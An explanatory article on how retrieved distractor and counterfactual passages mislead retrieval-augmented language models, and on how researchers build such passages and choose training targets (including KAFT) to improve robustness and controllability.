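# Training language models on noisy, distractor and counterfactual retrieved passages

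## Why retrieved passages mislead language models

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a search system fetches passages that look relevant to a question, and a language model answers the question with those passages added to its input. Developers adopted RAG because a model's training stops at some date and covers obscure subjects thinly, while a search index can include this week's news. But search systems also return passages that are off-topic, out of date or false, and these sometimes lead a model to give a wrong answer when it would have answered correctly without them.

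One remedy is to train the model further on inputs with bad passages deliberately added. This raises scores when bad passages are present, but why it does so is much less clear. The model may have learned to tell good passages from bad ones, or it may only have learned to rely less on all passages.

### One question, with and without a passage

Natural Questions is a test set of queries that people typed into Google. One asks who is playing Jason on the American soap opera *General Hospital*, and the answer is Steve Burton. In *Making Retrieval-Augmented Language Models Robust to Irrelevant Context*, Yoran, Wolfson and colleagues (2023) put this question to Llama-2-13B, an open model. The model answered correctly on its own but incorrectly when it was given a retrieved passage about Jason Gerhardt, an actor who played Cooper Barrett on the show. The passage matched the show and first name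 in the question but did not help answer it.

The component that fetched it, called the retriever, ranks passages by how well they match the question and gives the top ones to the model. A passage can match well without containing the answer. Yoran and colleagues mostly used Google Search to find passages on Wikipedia. A passage from which the correct answer follows is called a golden passage, and one without the answer is a distractor. Gerhardt's biography is a hard distractor because it is on the question's subject and tends to lead the model to a wrong answer. A counterfactual passage, such as a doctored page that names the wrong actor as Jason, supports a false answer outright.

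When Llama-2-13B answered "Steve Burton" from the question alone, it gave a closed-book answer. It drew on its parametric knowledge, which is what it can answer from its weights without reading a passage. This knowledge is patchy. In *When RAG Fails to Equalize*, Havaldar and Santus (2026) tested six models on about 2,100 listed companies and found that closed-book accuracy was higher for firms in large English-speaking markets than for firms in smaller markets. Supplying a correct summary of each company raised accuracy but did not close the gap.

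Much of the trouble comes from how a passage enters the model. A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and each token's probability, $p(x_i \mid x_{<i})$, depends on everything before it. RAG only puts the retrieved text $R$ in front, so the probability becomes $p(x_i \mid R;\, x_{<i})$. The passage is more text to condition on, and nothing in the formula marks it as doubtful or excludes it when it is irrelevant.

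A model can copy a wrong answer from a retrieved passage, but it can also make errors that aren't copied. Yoran and colleagues examined Natural Questions cases that the model had answered correctly without a passage but wrongly with one. The wrong answer appeared in the passage 77 percent of the time when the passage was a low-ranked search result for the same question, and 37 percent of the time when the passage was random. In the remaining cases, the model produced a wrong name that was not in the passage.

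Two more terms, since nearly every result depends on them. Supervised fine-tuning continues a model's training on a fairly small set of inputs, each paired with a target answer. For an input $x'$ (a question plus any passages) and a target answer $y$ made of $|y|$ tokens, the usual loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y|} \log P(y_t \mid x', y_{<t})$$

which is small when the model gives each token of the target a high probability. Training adjusts the weights to make it smaller. If the target is "Steve Burton", the adjustment makes those two words likelier after that input, whatever the input happened to contain.

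Exact match (EM) is the percentage of answers identical to a reference answer after light normalisation, such as ignoring capitals and punctuation. If the reference is "Steve Burton", the answer "Steve Burton, since 1991" counts as wrong. Drops in EM somewhat overstate the harm done by retrieved passages, because a passage can change the wording of an answer without making it wrong. When Yoran and colleagues checked apparent errors on Natural Questions by hand, 34 percent of those with low-ranked passages and 22 percent of those with random ones were paraphrases or defensible readings of an ambiguous question.

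### A passage should help or do nothing

Yoran and colleagues wanted relevant passages to improve a model's performance and irrelevant ones not to hurt it. Below, "robustness" refers to the second goal, meaning that a model given a bad passage should score no worse than it does closed-book, with no passage at all. Havaldar and Santus tested for this directly by counting the answers that flipped from right to wrong when they added a passage. Irrelevant text flipped some answers, and false text generally flipped more. Their false text was a summary of one company with another company's name written into it, which is close to a deliberate version of the Jason mix-up.

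The prompt affects how well a model uses helpful passages and ignores irrelevant ones when it has not been trained to do so. Yoran and colleagues gave Llama-2-13B a few worked examples before each question. When the examples contained no passages, the model scored 29.6 EM closed-book on Natural Questions, 41.0 with Google's top result and 28.2 with a random passage. It nearly did both, since the random passage lowered its score by only 1.4 points, or seven questions out of 500. When they added a top-ranked passage to each example and changed nothing else, the score with a random passage fell to 17.2. The passages in the examples were usually useful, and this led the model to rely too heavily on a worthless one.

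On StrategyQA, whose yes-or-no questions need unstated steps of reasoning, adding Google's top result lowered accuracy from 65.6% to 62.1%, even when the examples contained no passages.

Fine-tuning only on good passages can train the same over-use into the model's weights. Suppose every training input includes a golden passage. The model could learn to repeat whichever name in the passage best fits the question. Or it could learn a more careful rule, which is to check first that the passage answers the question and rely on memory if it doesn't. Both rules give the target answer on every training example, so they reach the same low loss, and training doesn't favour the careful one. The rules would give different answers on the Gerhardt passage, but the training data contains no passage like it.

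That argument concerns incentives, and a model might still learn the careful rule by luck or from its earlier training. In practice, it seems to do so only in part. Yoran and colleagues fine-tuned one copy of Llama-2-13B on only top-ranked passages and another on questions without passages. On Natural Questions, the first scored 31.4 EM when given random passages, while the second scored 34.1 without passages. On 2WikiMQA, whose questions require combining several facts, the scores were 37.5 and 42.2 on F1, which gives partial credit for overlapping words. Mixing bad passages into the training data closed most of both gaps. The test slightly favors the first model, since top-ranked passages aren't always golden and its training data probably included some distractors by accident.

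### Which passages do the most damage

Fang, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Noise Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Language Models with Adaptive Adversarial Training*, measured how much each type of bad passage harms a model's answers. They took 3,000 questions from three standard datasets and gave each model a golden passage, alone or with one bad passage. The models had no special training for the task. All of them are now several generations old, so their exact match (EM) scores may not reflect how current models perform.

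| Model | Golden passage only | + irrelevant | + related, no answer | + counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 51.80 | 42.87 | 39.73 | 38.37 |
| Llama-2-13B | 55.00 | 49.47 | 47.97 | 47.17 |
| Llama-2-70B | 56.56 | 55.13 | 51.33 | 48.27 |
| Qwen-7B | 47.07 | 46.06 | 40.50 | 36.90 |
| Qwen-14B | 51.43 | 51.20 | 46.16 | 41.30 |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 60.50 | 60.30 | 56.89 | 54.64 |

In every row, irrelevant passages do the least harm, related passages without the answer do more, and counterfactual passages do the most. Larger models handle irrelevant passages much better. These lowered Llama-2-7B's score by 8.9 points and Llama-2-70B's by 1.4. Size helps much less with counterfactual passages, which still lowered the 70B model's score by 8.3 points and hurt Qwen-14B as much as Qwen-7B. Irrelevant text isn't always harmful, and *MUDDLE* (2026), a benchmark paper on document understanding,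 cites earlier work in which some off-topic documents improved the answers.

These drops occurred even though the golden passage, which contains the right answer, stayed in the input. The table doesn't directly measure robustness in the sense above, because it compares against answers given with a good passage, not closed-book answers. In the counterfactual column, the model sees two passages that disagree, one of them an altered copy of real text, and often has little besides its own memory to help it choose between them.

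Fang and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on golden passages alone, which gives a second test of the argument about incentives. The results were mixed. The model's score with a golden passage rose to 74.03, and adding an irrelevant passage now lowered it by only 1.3 points, so the model had learned to ignore unrelated text without being trained on any. A related passage still lowered the score to 66.33, and a counterfactual one to 65.40. Training on golden passages alone seems to teach a model to ignore passages that nobody would mistake for an answer, but it can still be misled by more plausible ones like the Gerhardt passage.

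### Are newer models still distracted?

Hard distractors can still mislead models that reason at length before they answer. In *Lost in the Noise*, Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026) tested seven reasoning models from 2025 on 2,766 questions from eleven existing benchmarks. They presented each question without added noise, with random documents, with an unrelated chat history, and with hard distractors. On MultihopRAG, where answers draw on several documents, the score of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 84.0 without noise to 81.0 with random documents and 33.0 with hard distractors. On Musique, another multi-step set, it fell from 87.3 to 85.0 and 37.4. The losses with hard distractors are much larger than any in the 2024 table.

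The effects of distractors also vary widely. On SealQA, a set of difficult search questions, hard distractors lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's score only from 65.6 to 64.0. On MultihopRAG, they cost OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b less than five points, while DeepSeek-R1 fell from 70.0 to 63.3 with hard distractors and to 41.0 with random documents. The paper's headline figure, a drop of up to 80 percent, comes from a small distilled model with 8 billion parameters. It measures the drop in a harmonic mean over all eleven benchmarks, which a single near-zero score can pull down. With distractors, this model scored 0.8 on a retail customer-service task, down from an already low 10.2 without them.

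Longer reasoning did not help the models overcome distractors. Lee and colleagues found that distractors more similar to the question led to both lower accuracy and longer reasoning, as if the model kept searching the passage for information it didn't contain. Among several answers to the same question, the longer ones were less accurate wherever hard distractors were present. Within the Qwen3 family, larger models did better up to about 8 billion parameters, but the 14 and 32 billion parameter models gave nearly identical results.

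In *Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge*, Hu, Singh and colleagues (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini on 144 questions about changing facts. It answered 70.8% correctly with only the needed pages, 64.6% with outdated pages added, and 55.6% with a mixture of outdated and off-target pages added. False pages lowered accuracy to 43.1%, and to 34.0% when the researchers also hid the web addresses. Swapping the addresses of true and false pages without changing their text lowered accuracy by 23.6 points, which suggests that the model's apparent ability to tell true pages from false ones depended largely on the addresses.

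By contrast, *VELD-QA* (Sourati, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested models on questions about long PDF documents, giving them either the supporting pages alone or the entire document. With the entire document, Gemini 2.5 Pro's score fell from 74.0 to 56.0. Claude Opus 5.5, a much newer model, fell only from 81.7 to 79.1, and GPT-6 Astra from 80.2 to 75.4. This is an easier test than one with planted false text, because the extra pages were genuine text from the same document and the models read the longer documents in batches. Neither study tested the newest models on false pages. Those models may well be mostly unaffected by extra genuine text but still misled by false text, but that is a guess.

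### Judgment or neglect

Suppose fine-tuning a model on bad passages brings its score with random passages back up to the closed-book level. This would meet the second part of the goal, but a model that ignored all passages would get the same score, because it would give its closed-book answers whatever the retriever returned.

Yoran and colleagues tested a way to handle irrelevant passages without further training the language model. A small separate model checked whether the passage supported the proposed answer, and if it didn't, they used the closed-book answer instead. On 2WikiMQA, Llama-2-13B scored 32.0 closed-book and 27.0 with a random passage. The check raised the second score to 32.0, so random passages no longer hurt performance. But it also rejected many useful passages, which cut the score with Google's top result from 56.0 to 39.9, a loss that testing only on random passages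 would have missed.

A model that disregards bad passages may be using passages selectively, still following the good ones, or it may be relying less on all passages. Telling these apart requires testing the model on passages it should follow. The most revealing are relevant passages that contradict the model's memory. Controllability is the model's ability to change its answer to follow such a passage.

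On *General Hospital*, Steve Burton played Jason until he left the show in 2012, and Billy Miller played him from 2014 to 2017. A model asked in 2015 who plays Jason might have learned that it was Burton, but have a current cast list in its input. A selective model would answer Miller, while a neglectful one would still answer Burton. If the input contained only Jason Gerhardt's biography, which doesn't answer the question, both would answer Burton.

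## How the bad passages are made

A model learns to judge passages only if it can't identify the bad ones in its training data by superficial signs. If every bad passage covers an unrelated subject, or has a wrong name pasted into a paragraph that otherwise still describes the right person, the model can get every training example right by looking for those signs, and it won't learn to recognise a false passage that lacks them. Researchers use four main kinds of bad passage: random passages, low-ranked search results, hard distractors and counterfactual passages.

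### Random passages and low-ranked results

Fang and colleagues made random passages by pairing a question with a passage that their search system had returned for a different question. Li, Rawat and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models with Controllable Working Memory*, likewise drew passages from elsewhere in the same dataset. This imitates a complete search failure, such as returning a page about bridges for a question about a soap opera. Random passages are very easy to make, and their labels are nearly always right, because a page about bridges is very unlikely to answer a question about a soap opera. Their weakness is that a model can recognize them by subject alone. Fine-tuning on golden passages alone taught Llama-2-7B to ignore most random passages, so adding them to the training data probably teaches a model little about harder cases.

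Some bad passages are low-ranked search results for the training question. Such a passage usually shares some words with the question and resembles what a search returns when it finds nothing good. But rank doesn't reliably indicate whether a passage contains the answer, which is sometimes in the tenth result and sometimes missing from the first. For each training question, Yoran and colleagues used the top result, a low-ranked result or a random passage, with equal probability.

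Training on many passages that lack the answer can teach a model to neglect retrieved passages in general. Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021) measured this risk in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*. They fine-tuned T5, an older Google model, several times on Natural Questions, each time with unaltered passages from a different rank in the search results. The fewer of the training passages contained the answer, the more often the model later repeated a memorised answer when a relevant passage gave a different one. The training target was always the correct answer, even when the passage didn't contain it, so a model trained on poor passages gained little from using them.

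### Hard distractors

Fang and colleagues retrieved ten Wikipedia passages for each question, removed the golden ones and kept the most relevant of the rest. Li and colleagues took some of their bad passages from SQuAD 2.0, a reading test in which people had marked certain questions as unanswerable from the passage. One such question asks how British art survived in Normandy, but the passage is about how Norman art survived in Britain. A model that Li and colleagues had fine-tuned in the standard way answered "stonework or metalwork", which is how Norman art survived, according to the passage.

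This repeats the Jason Gerhardt mistake, and better search systems don't prevent it. *The Distracting Effect* (Amiraz, Cuconasu and colleagues, 2025) found that among passages without the answer, higher-ranked ones misled models more. Adding a reranker, a second model that reorders the first results, made the irrelevant passages near the top even more misleading, because a passage that passes two relevance checks looks very relevant. These hard distractors mislead the model that writes the answer, unlike the similar passages search engineers collect as "hard negatives", which mislead the search system.

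### A score for how distracting a passage is

Amiraz and colleagues also proposed a way to measure this. They show a model one question and one passage that lacks the answer, and instruct it to answer only from the passage or else output "NO-RESPONSE". The distracting effect of passage $p$ for question $q$ is

$$\mathrm{DE}_q(p) = 1 - P(\text{NO-RESPONSE} \mid q, p)$$

so it runs from 0, when the model is certain to abstain, to 1, when it is certain to answer. In practice they read off the probability of the phrase's first token. The model doesn't have to write anything, which keeps the scoring cheap. They call a passage hard if it scores above 0.8 and weak if it scores below 0.2.

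One question asks which movie has the song "On the Road Again", and the correct answer is *Honeysuckle Rose*. A model wrote a passage that mentions, as a popular misconception, that the song first appeared in *Smokey and the Bandit II*. Given this passage, Llama-3.2-3B assigned "NO-RESPONSE" a probability of 0.032. The distracting effect is 1 minus that probability, or 0.968, which is well into the hard range. Llama-3.3-70B assigned "NO-RESPONSE" a probability of 0.957, for a score of only 0.043. Another passage, about different Willie Nelson songs in different films, scored 0.023 on Llama-3.2-3B. The misconception passage scored 1.000 on Falcon-3-3B, which answered *Smokey and the Bandit II* even when it also had the golden passage.

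The score measures a failure to abstain, which isn't quite the same as being misled. A model that fails to follow the instruction and answers *Honeysuckle Rose* from memory would also produce a score close to 1. Amiraz and colleagues argue that this would affect all passages for a given question about equally, so the scores still rank them properly. That seems right, but it is a weaker justification for fixed cut-offs at 0.8 and 0.2. Falcon-3-3B often failed to abstain whatever the passage, and most passages counted as hard for it.

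However, the score does predict harm. On Natural Questions, Llama-3.1-8B answered 80.6% of questions correctly with the golden passage alone, 80.1% with a weak distractor added, and 73.9% with a hard one. The figures for the 70B model were 81.1%, 80.1% and 75.2%. An answer counted as correct if it contained the reference answer, which is a looser standard than EM. Scores from different models also correlated strongly, so a distractor found with one model should usually work on another. Two models can still score the same passage very differently, as they did with the song passage.

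### Searching for the worst distractors

With the score in hand, Amiraz and colleagues compared several ways of finding hard distractors. The simplest was ordinary search, with or without a reranker, after removing passages that supported the answer. They also tried a skewed search. Many search systems turn each text into a vector, a list of numbers, and return the passages whose vectors lie closest to the question's. The skewed version searches with

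$$E_Q(q) - \lambda E_D(a)$$

where $E_Q(q)$ is the question's vector and $E_D(a)$ is the answer's. Subtracting the answer steers the search towards the question's subject but away from its solution. A weight of $\lambda = 1$ worked best. At 0.5 the search returned nearly the same passages as before, and at 2 it often drifted off the subject.

For small collections, which may hold only one document on a subject, Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote four types of distractor. The first discusses a related topic, such as the birth date of Abraham Lincoln's son when the question is about Lincoln's own. The second describes a hypothetical situation in which the answer would be different. The third mentions a wrong answer but denies it, and the fourth hedges a wrong answer with words like "may have". These last two types are close to counterfactual passages because they present a wrong answer, though they don't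 quite assert it.

Ordinary search with a reranker found the most distracting passage more often than any other method. But another method did better for about 48 percent of questions, so trying them all and keeping the highest-scoring passages worked better than using search alone. Among the passages that were written rather than retrieved, hedged ones were the most distracting on average and related-topic ones the least.

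### Does training on them help?

Amiraz and colleagues then fine-tuned two Llama models on 800 Natural Questions items, each with five passages and the correct answer as the target. They built three versions of the training set. The first used the top five search results. The second used the top five after reranking, which roughly matches conventional RAG training data. In the third, hard version, half of the items had one relevant passage and the four most distracting passages that any method had found, and the other half had five distractors and no relevant passage. The test sets mixed cases built in all three ways. The table gives accuracy in percent.

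| Model and test set | No fine-tuning | Search results | Reranked results | Hard distractors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B, Natural Questions | 37.9 | 40.7 | 39.7 | 42.8 |
| 3B, PopQA | 35.9 | 40.1 | 39.1 | 43.2 |
| 3B, TriviaQA | 67.8 | 67.6 | 64.7 | 74.5 |
| 3B, WebQuestions | 41.9 | 42.1 | 41.3 | 49.7 |
| 8B, Natural Questions | 40.3 | 46.9 | 47.0 | 49.4 |
| 8B, PopQA | 39.3 | 49.5 | 51.2 | 50.4 |
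| 8B, TriviaQA | 73.5 | 78.7 | 79.4 | 82.0 |
| 8B, WebQuestions | 40.6 | 48.0 | 48.6 | 51.0 |

Hard distractors gave the best result in seven of the eight rows. In the eighth, the 8B model on PopQA, the difference wasn't statistically significant. The paper reports a gain of up to 7.5 percent over conventional training data, which is the difference in accuracy points for the 3B model on WebQuestions (7.6 in the rounded table). Three of the four test sets came from datasets the models hadn't trained on, so the benefit wasn't limited to one style of question.

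Most of the improvement came from questions where none of the five passages was relevant and the model had to rely on memory. On those questions, training on hard distractors instead of search results raised the 8B model's accuracy on Natural Questions from 21.0% to 32.0%. Where a relevant passage was present, accuracy fell from 62.4% to 59.8%, so the model may have learned to neglect the passages slightly. The 3B model's results fit that explanation less well, because on three of the four test sets it improved even when a relevant passage was present.

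The difficulty of the distractors also may not explain the whole gain. Half of the hard training items had no relevant passage by design, whereas the paper's accuracy figures for Natural Questions imply that only about a fifth of items with ordinary search results lacked one. The models trained on the hard set therefore got much more training in answering from memory, and nobody ran a control that used ordinary distractors with the same share of items lacking a relevant passage.

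Whether training on hard distractors helps also depends on the test passages. When these were plain search results, the 8B model trained on hard distractors did slightly worse than the one trained on search results on all four test sets, by 0.4 points on WebQuestions and up to 3.1 on Natural Questions. When the test passages were hard distractors, it did much better, scoring 47.6% against 39.1% on Natural Questions. Developers whose search system rarely returns such misleading passages might get worse results from this training.

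### Counterfactual passages by entity substitution

Counterfactual passages imitate sources that are mistaken, out of date or tampered with. *Desiderata for the Context Use of Question Answering Systems* (2024), a survey, lists entity substitution as the most popular way to make a passage contradict what a model has memorized. Longpre and colleagues developed the version that later work mostly follows.

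The program starts from a question $q$, its answer $a$ and a golden passage $c$. In one example, the question asks whom the US fought in World War 1, the answer is "Germany", and the passage begins, "The United States declared war on Germany on April 6, 1917". The program uses name-recognition software to check whether the answer is a person, date, number, organisation or location, and discards the question if it is none of these. It then draws a replacement $a'$ of the same type at random from the answers to other questions in the dataset, in this case the location "Taiwan". Replacing every mention of Germany, so that the United States declares war on Taiwan, turns $(q, a, c)$ into $(q, a', c')$.

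Other researchers have varied the method. Fang and colleagues used only questions with at least two golden passages, so that they could alter one and leave another intact. Li and colleagues had a language model generate the false answer after showing it several pairs of real and fake answers. For the country where Warsaw Pact officials met to dissolve their alliance, the model replaced Hungary with Russia, a more believable answer than a random draw would usually produce.

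Replacing an answer with another of the same type usually keeps the sentence grammatical. Longpre and colleagues checked 80 to 100 passages of each kind by hand and found the answer grammatical in 98 percent of the originals, 84 percent of same-type swaps and 16 percent of swaps between types. But five types are very coarse, and the program produced errors such as "The His Airness River" for the River Jordan, using Michael Jordan's nickname, and a statement that the US has "1000 sq metres farmers".

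### What the swap leaves behind

Even when a swap is grammatical, the rest of the passage still describes the original answer. In *Why So Gullible?*, Hong, Kim and colleagues (2023) give the example of a passage on Victoria's Secret where the swap replaces the founder, Roy Raymond, with Patrick Denham, but the founder's wife is still Gaye Raymond. They found such mismatches in 27.5 percent of the swapped passages they examined.

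A model trained to reject such passages could learn to check whether the surnames agree, without knowing anything about Victoria's Secret. It would do well on any test built with the same swapping program, but it would fail on a false account whose writer had also changed the wife's name.

Models without this training already seem to detect these clashes. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth*, gave ChatGPT a passage stating that London, the capital of the USA, has the Washington Monument. When asked for the capital of the USA, it answered Washington, D.C. Across eight models, answers from memory were common when the passage was made by a swap, even though the models were instructed to use the passage.

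Xie and colleagues then had ChatGPT write false passages from scratch, giving it a question and a false answer to support with made-up evidence. In one case, it wrote that Néma is the capital of the Kingdom of France and that the French government's website lists it as such. A separate model checked that each passage supported its answer. When models saw only passages like these, they were mostly no longer resistant to the false answers. With two such passages in the input, ChatGPT gave the answer from its memory in 3.7 percent of the cases where it chose either that answer or the false one, and GPT-4 did so in 8.9 percent.

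The written passages are more coherent, but they also argue for the false answer over several sentences, so part of the effect may come from the argument. Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, argues that coherence explains why earlier studies disagreed about how often models keep their original answers when a passage contradicts them, though he infers this from those studies and didn't test it. One of his own results fits the idea. He gave newer models a single sentence naming, for example, the wrong director of a film, with no argument for the false answer and no surrounding text to clash with it. Claude Sonnet 4.6 adopted the false answer 99.1% of the time and GPT-5.5 98.4%.

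Even that experiment produced some absurd replacements, because they only had to belong to the same category as the true answer. One sentence named John Farrow as the director of *Breaking Bad*, which was made decades after he died. A model that rejects this sentence is at least judging the claim, but the check it uses would not catch a competent forger.

### Do written passages solve the problem?

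Hong and colleagues had GPT-4 alter existing passages. Each new version had to stay close to the original length, still offer an answer to the question and no longer support the correct answer. In the sample they checked, no passage had context that didn't match its new answer. GPT-4 often rewrote nearby sentences to fit the new answer, and sometimes most of the passage.

Passages written by GPT-4 hurt GPT-3.5 more than swaps did. With 35 percent of its passages doctored, GPT-3.5 scored 22.7 EM with swaps and 16.0 with GPT-4's passages. FiD, an older model that encodes each passage separately, did about equally badly with both kinds, scoring 28.1 with swaps and 28.5 with GPT-4's passages.

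Passages written by a language model may have telltale signs of their own. Hong and colleagues trained a small classifier to flag doctored passages. With a quarter of the passages doctored by swapping, 95.8% of those it flagged were really doctored (precision), and it caught 64.8% of all the doctored ones (recall). When trained on model-written passages, it detected them with 96.6% precision and 63.1% recall. They were about as easy to catch as the swapped ones, even though they lacked the clumsy mismatches that swapping creates. The classifier may have recognised false claims, or it may have recognised the style of a language model, since the genuine passages came from Wikipedia. Hong and colleagues accept that text from language models has artefacts. One precaution would be to have the same model reword some true passages as well, so that style no longer separates the true passages from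 the false ones.

Hong and colleagues also argue that their classifier didn't depend on shortcuts, because it still helped on TriviaQA after training only on Natural Questions. But the TriviaQA passages in that test were altered by the same swapping procedure, so a shortcut for spotting swaps would work there too. A later experiment is more informative. They concluded from it that the classifier had to train on both swapped and written passages to handle the two together, which shouldn't be necessary if it had a general ability to recognise false claims.

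### Passages with the wrong label

All of these recipes depend on knowing which passages support the answer, and training sets are so large that a program does the labeling. If the program only checks whether a passage contains the answer, it can make two kinds of mistakes. A passage that mentions Steve Burton winning an award, but not whom he played, would be labeled as supporting the answer to the *General Hospital* question even though it doesn't. The program would also mislabel a passage stating that Samuel Clemens wrote *Tom Sawyer* as a distractor, because it supports the answer "Mark Twain" without containing that name.

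Counterfactual passages can also have wrong labels. If a swap replaces Samuel Clemens with Mark Twain, the passage is still true. Xie and colleagues wrote passages to contradict what a model had memorized, which is sometimes wrong. When one model gave the wrong producer for the film *The Cardinal*, the passage written to contradict that answer contained the right name.

The simplest filter is a string match, which looks for the answer's exact words. Li and colleagues found that on TriviaQA this left many passages that didn't support the answer, so they added a word-overlap filter, which compares the passage with the question. Suppose the question is who plays Jason on *General Hospital*, and the answer is Burton. A passage about Burton's award that mentions neither Jason nor *General Hospital* would fail the overlap filter. A passage reporting that Burton had lunch with the actor who plays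 Jason on *General Hospital* would pass both filters without supporting the answer. Catching this kind of passage requires an entailment model, which predicts whether one text follows from another. Amiraz and colleagues used one to test whether the passage implied the statement "the answer to {question} is {answer}".

Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Sufficient Context*, compared such filters on 115 deliberately difficult, human-labelled cases. Their percentages imply that 62 of the passages held enough information to answer the question and 53 did not. String matching missed 15 of the 62 and wrongly accepted 7 of the 53. An entailment model, from the same work that Amiraz and colleagues drew on, missed 17 and wrongly accepted 3. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, given instructions and one example, missed 4 and wrongly accepted 4. The sample is small, but it suggests that entailment models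 are strict and may reject good passages.

An entailment model is therefore more useful for confirming golden passages than for confirming distractors. Li and colleagues kept a TriviaQA passage as golden only if it passed every filter. To collect distractors, Amiraz and colleagues threw out any passage that contained or entailed the answer. Both groups discarded some usable passages to keep the labels cleaner.

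Although Gemini scores better, the program still needs the correct answer to tell a golden passage from a counterfactual one. Joren and colleagues count a passage as sufficient if it supports any plausible answer, even a false one, so that the filter can work without the correct answer. By that definition, the passage about the war on Taiwan is as sufficient as the original about Germany.

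## Which answer the model is taught to give

A developer can use the same false passage to train a model to rely on its sources, to discount them or to decline to answer, depending on the target answer paired with the passage.

In one example, Li and colleagues doctored a passage used to answer the question of which country Warsaw Pact officials met in to dissolve their alliance. In the original passage, ministers from the remaining member countries disband the Pact at a meeting in Hungary in February 1991. The doctored version changes only the country, to Russia.

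### One doctored passage, four targets

Suppose the target is "Hungary", the true answer. If the model has already learned where the meeting took place, this example teaches it to keep the correct answer when a passage contradicts it. That is sensible when the passages come from the open web and the questions concern well-documented facts. But if the model hasn't learned the location, it has no way to infer "Hungary" and can only memorise the fact or guess.

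Training the model to answer "Russia" teaches it to follow the passage over its memory. The false country stands in for any fact that changed after the model's original training. A developer whose passages come from a company's current price list wants this behaviour. It is risky when the passages come from a search engine full of unreliable pages, and *Does RAG Know When Retrieval Is Wrong?* (2026) points out that relying more on retrieved evidence is wrong when the evidence is false.

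The undoctored passage teaches a model to answer from the passage much less well, because a knowledgeable model can produce the target answer, "Hungary", without reading it. With the doctored passage, a model that answers from memory gets the example wrong. *Beyond Black-Box Interventions* (2025) cites earlier work in which fine-tuning on many answers the model already knew made it rely more on memory.

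A third option is to train the model to give its own closed-book answer. If that answer is "Hungary", the target is the same as the true answer. If it is "Poland", which is wrong, the model is trained to repeat its mistake whatever the passage contains. That is hard to defend when the passage answers the question. It makes more sense when the passage is irrelevant, such as one about the signing of the Warsaw Pact in Poland in 1955, because where the alliance was founded has no bearing on where it ended and shouldn't change the model's answer, right or wrong.

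Finally, the target could be a refusal, such as "I don't know". Pairing a refusal with the doctored passage teaches the model not to answer when its sources conflict. This may suit medical or legal work, where a wrong answer can do more harm than no answer, but the model then refuses even when it could have answered correctly from its training. Refusal is easier to justify when the passage is irrelevant and the model can't answer from its training either, or when the developer wants answers only from the supplied documents.

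A training set can't simply mix these policies. If half of the doctored passages have true target answers and half have false ones, the model needs some sign of which passages to follow, and a swapped country name doesn't provide one.

### KAFT's order of priority

Li and colleagues combined several of these targets in a method they call knowledge-aware fine-tuning (KAFT). It ranks the model's sources:

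$$\text{relevant passage} > \text{memory} > \text{irrelevant passage}$$

KAFT counts a passage as relevant if it implies an answer to the question, even a false one. A passage altered to support a false answer is therefore relevant, and KAFT trains the model to give that answer rather than the one it remembers.

Let $M$ be the model before fine-tuning and $M'$ the model afterwards, and let $c+q$ be the passage joined to the question. The label $r$ is 1 for a relevant passage and 0 for an irrelevant one. KAFT trains the model towards two equations:

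$$r=1:\quad M'(c+q)=a$$

$$r=0:\quad M'(c+q)=M(q)$$

Here $a$ is the answer that the passage supports, so for the doctored passage it is "Russia". In the second equation, an irrelevant passage leaves the answer where it stood before fine-tuning. The model never sees $r$ and has to work out relevance from the text. Applied to the Warsaw Pact question, the equations give these targets:

| Passage in the input | Target answer |
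|---|---|
| Original, naming Hungary | Hungary (from context) |
| Doctored, naming Russia | Russia (from context) |
| Irrelevant | The closed-book answer (irrelevant context) |
| None | The closed-book answer (empty context) |

The words in parentheses are part of the target, so the model also learns to report how it classified the passage. The model writes from left to right, so it can't use these words to produce the answer that comes before them. Li and colleagues included them to make the output easier to interpret.

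KAFT collects the closed-book answers by giving the model each question before fine-tuning, after a few worked examples. Some of these examples pair questions the model usually got wrong with "I don't know" or a question mark, to encourage it to abstain when unsure. When it abstains, the target is recorded as "unsure", so KAFT also teaches some refusals. Confident mistakes are kept as targets, so a model that wrongly remembered "Poland" would be trained to give that answer whenever the passage was irrelevant.

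There is some independent support for deliberately training on known errors. *The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* (2025) found that models writing long answers made up the fewest facts when they "believed" the claims in their training data, whether or not the claims came from a verified source. Li and colleagues also limited the number of errors. By their published sampling weights, about 87 percent of the SQuAD examples with randomly drawn passages had a correct closed-book answer as the target. Only about one in twenty of all training examples had a counterfactual passage.

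A practical drawback is that every model needs its own training set, because models remember different things. Li and colleagues suggested, but didn't test, a version that computes the closed-book answer during training. For each irrelevant passage, the model would run once with the passage and once without it, and the loss would be

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathrm{CE}\big(M'(c+q),\ \mathrm{sg}(M'(q))\big)$$

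where CE is cross-entropy, which measures how far the first output is from the second. The "stop-gradient" operation, sg, holds the second output fixed, so that training moves the answer given with the passage towards the closed-book answer and not the reverse.

### What KAFT achieved

Li and colleagues fine-tuned two sizes of T5 and three sizes (8, 62 and 540 billion parameters) of PaLM, a later family of Google models. They left out the smaller T5 models, whose knowledge they could not measure because those models responded too poorly to worked examples.

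Their controllability test used questions that all five models could answer from memory, paired with TriviaQA passages altered to give a false answer. The test is hard because the model has to give the false answer instead of the one it memorized. An output passed if it contained more than 80 percent of the words in the false answer, not counting common words like "the". Their robustness test used the SQuAD questions that people had marked as unanswerable from the passage. An output passed if fewer than half of its words appeared in the passage.

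This robustness test is looser than the definition used so far, because the answer doesn't have to be right or match the closed-book answer. When asked how British art survived in Normandy, the KAFT model replied "In museums" and marked the passage as irrelevant, which counts as a pass. A model that ignored every passage would also pass, so the robustness score means little without the controllability score.

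KAFT improved both controllability and robustness. On PaLM 540B, its controllability was 24 times that of a model fine-tuned in the standard way, with similar scores on ordinary reading questions. Since controllability cannot exceed 100 percent, the standard model must have followed at most about 4 percent of the contradicting passages. KAFT's robustness was six times that of the standard model and 1.6 times that of PaLM before any fine-tuning.

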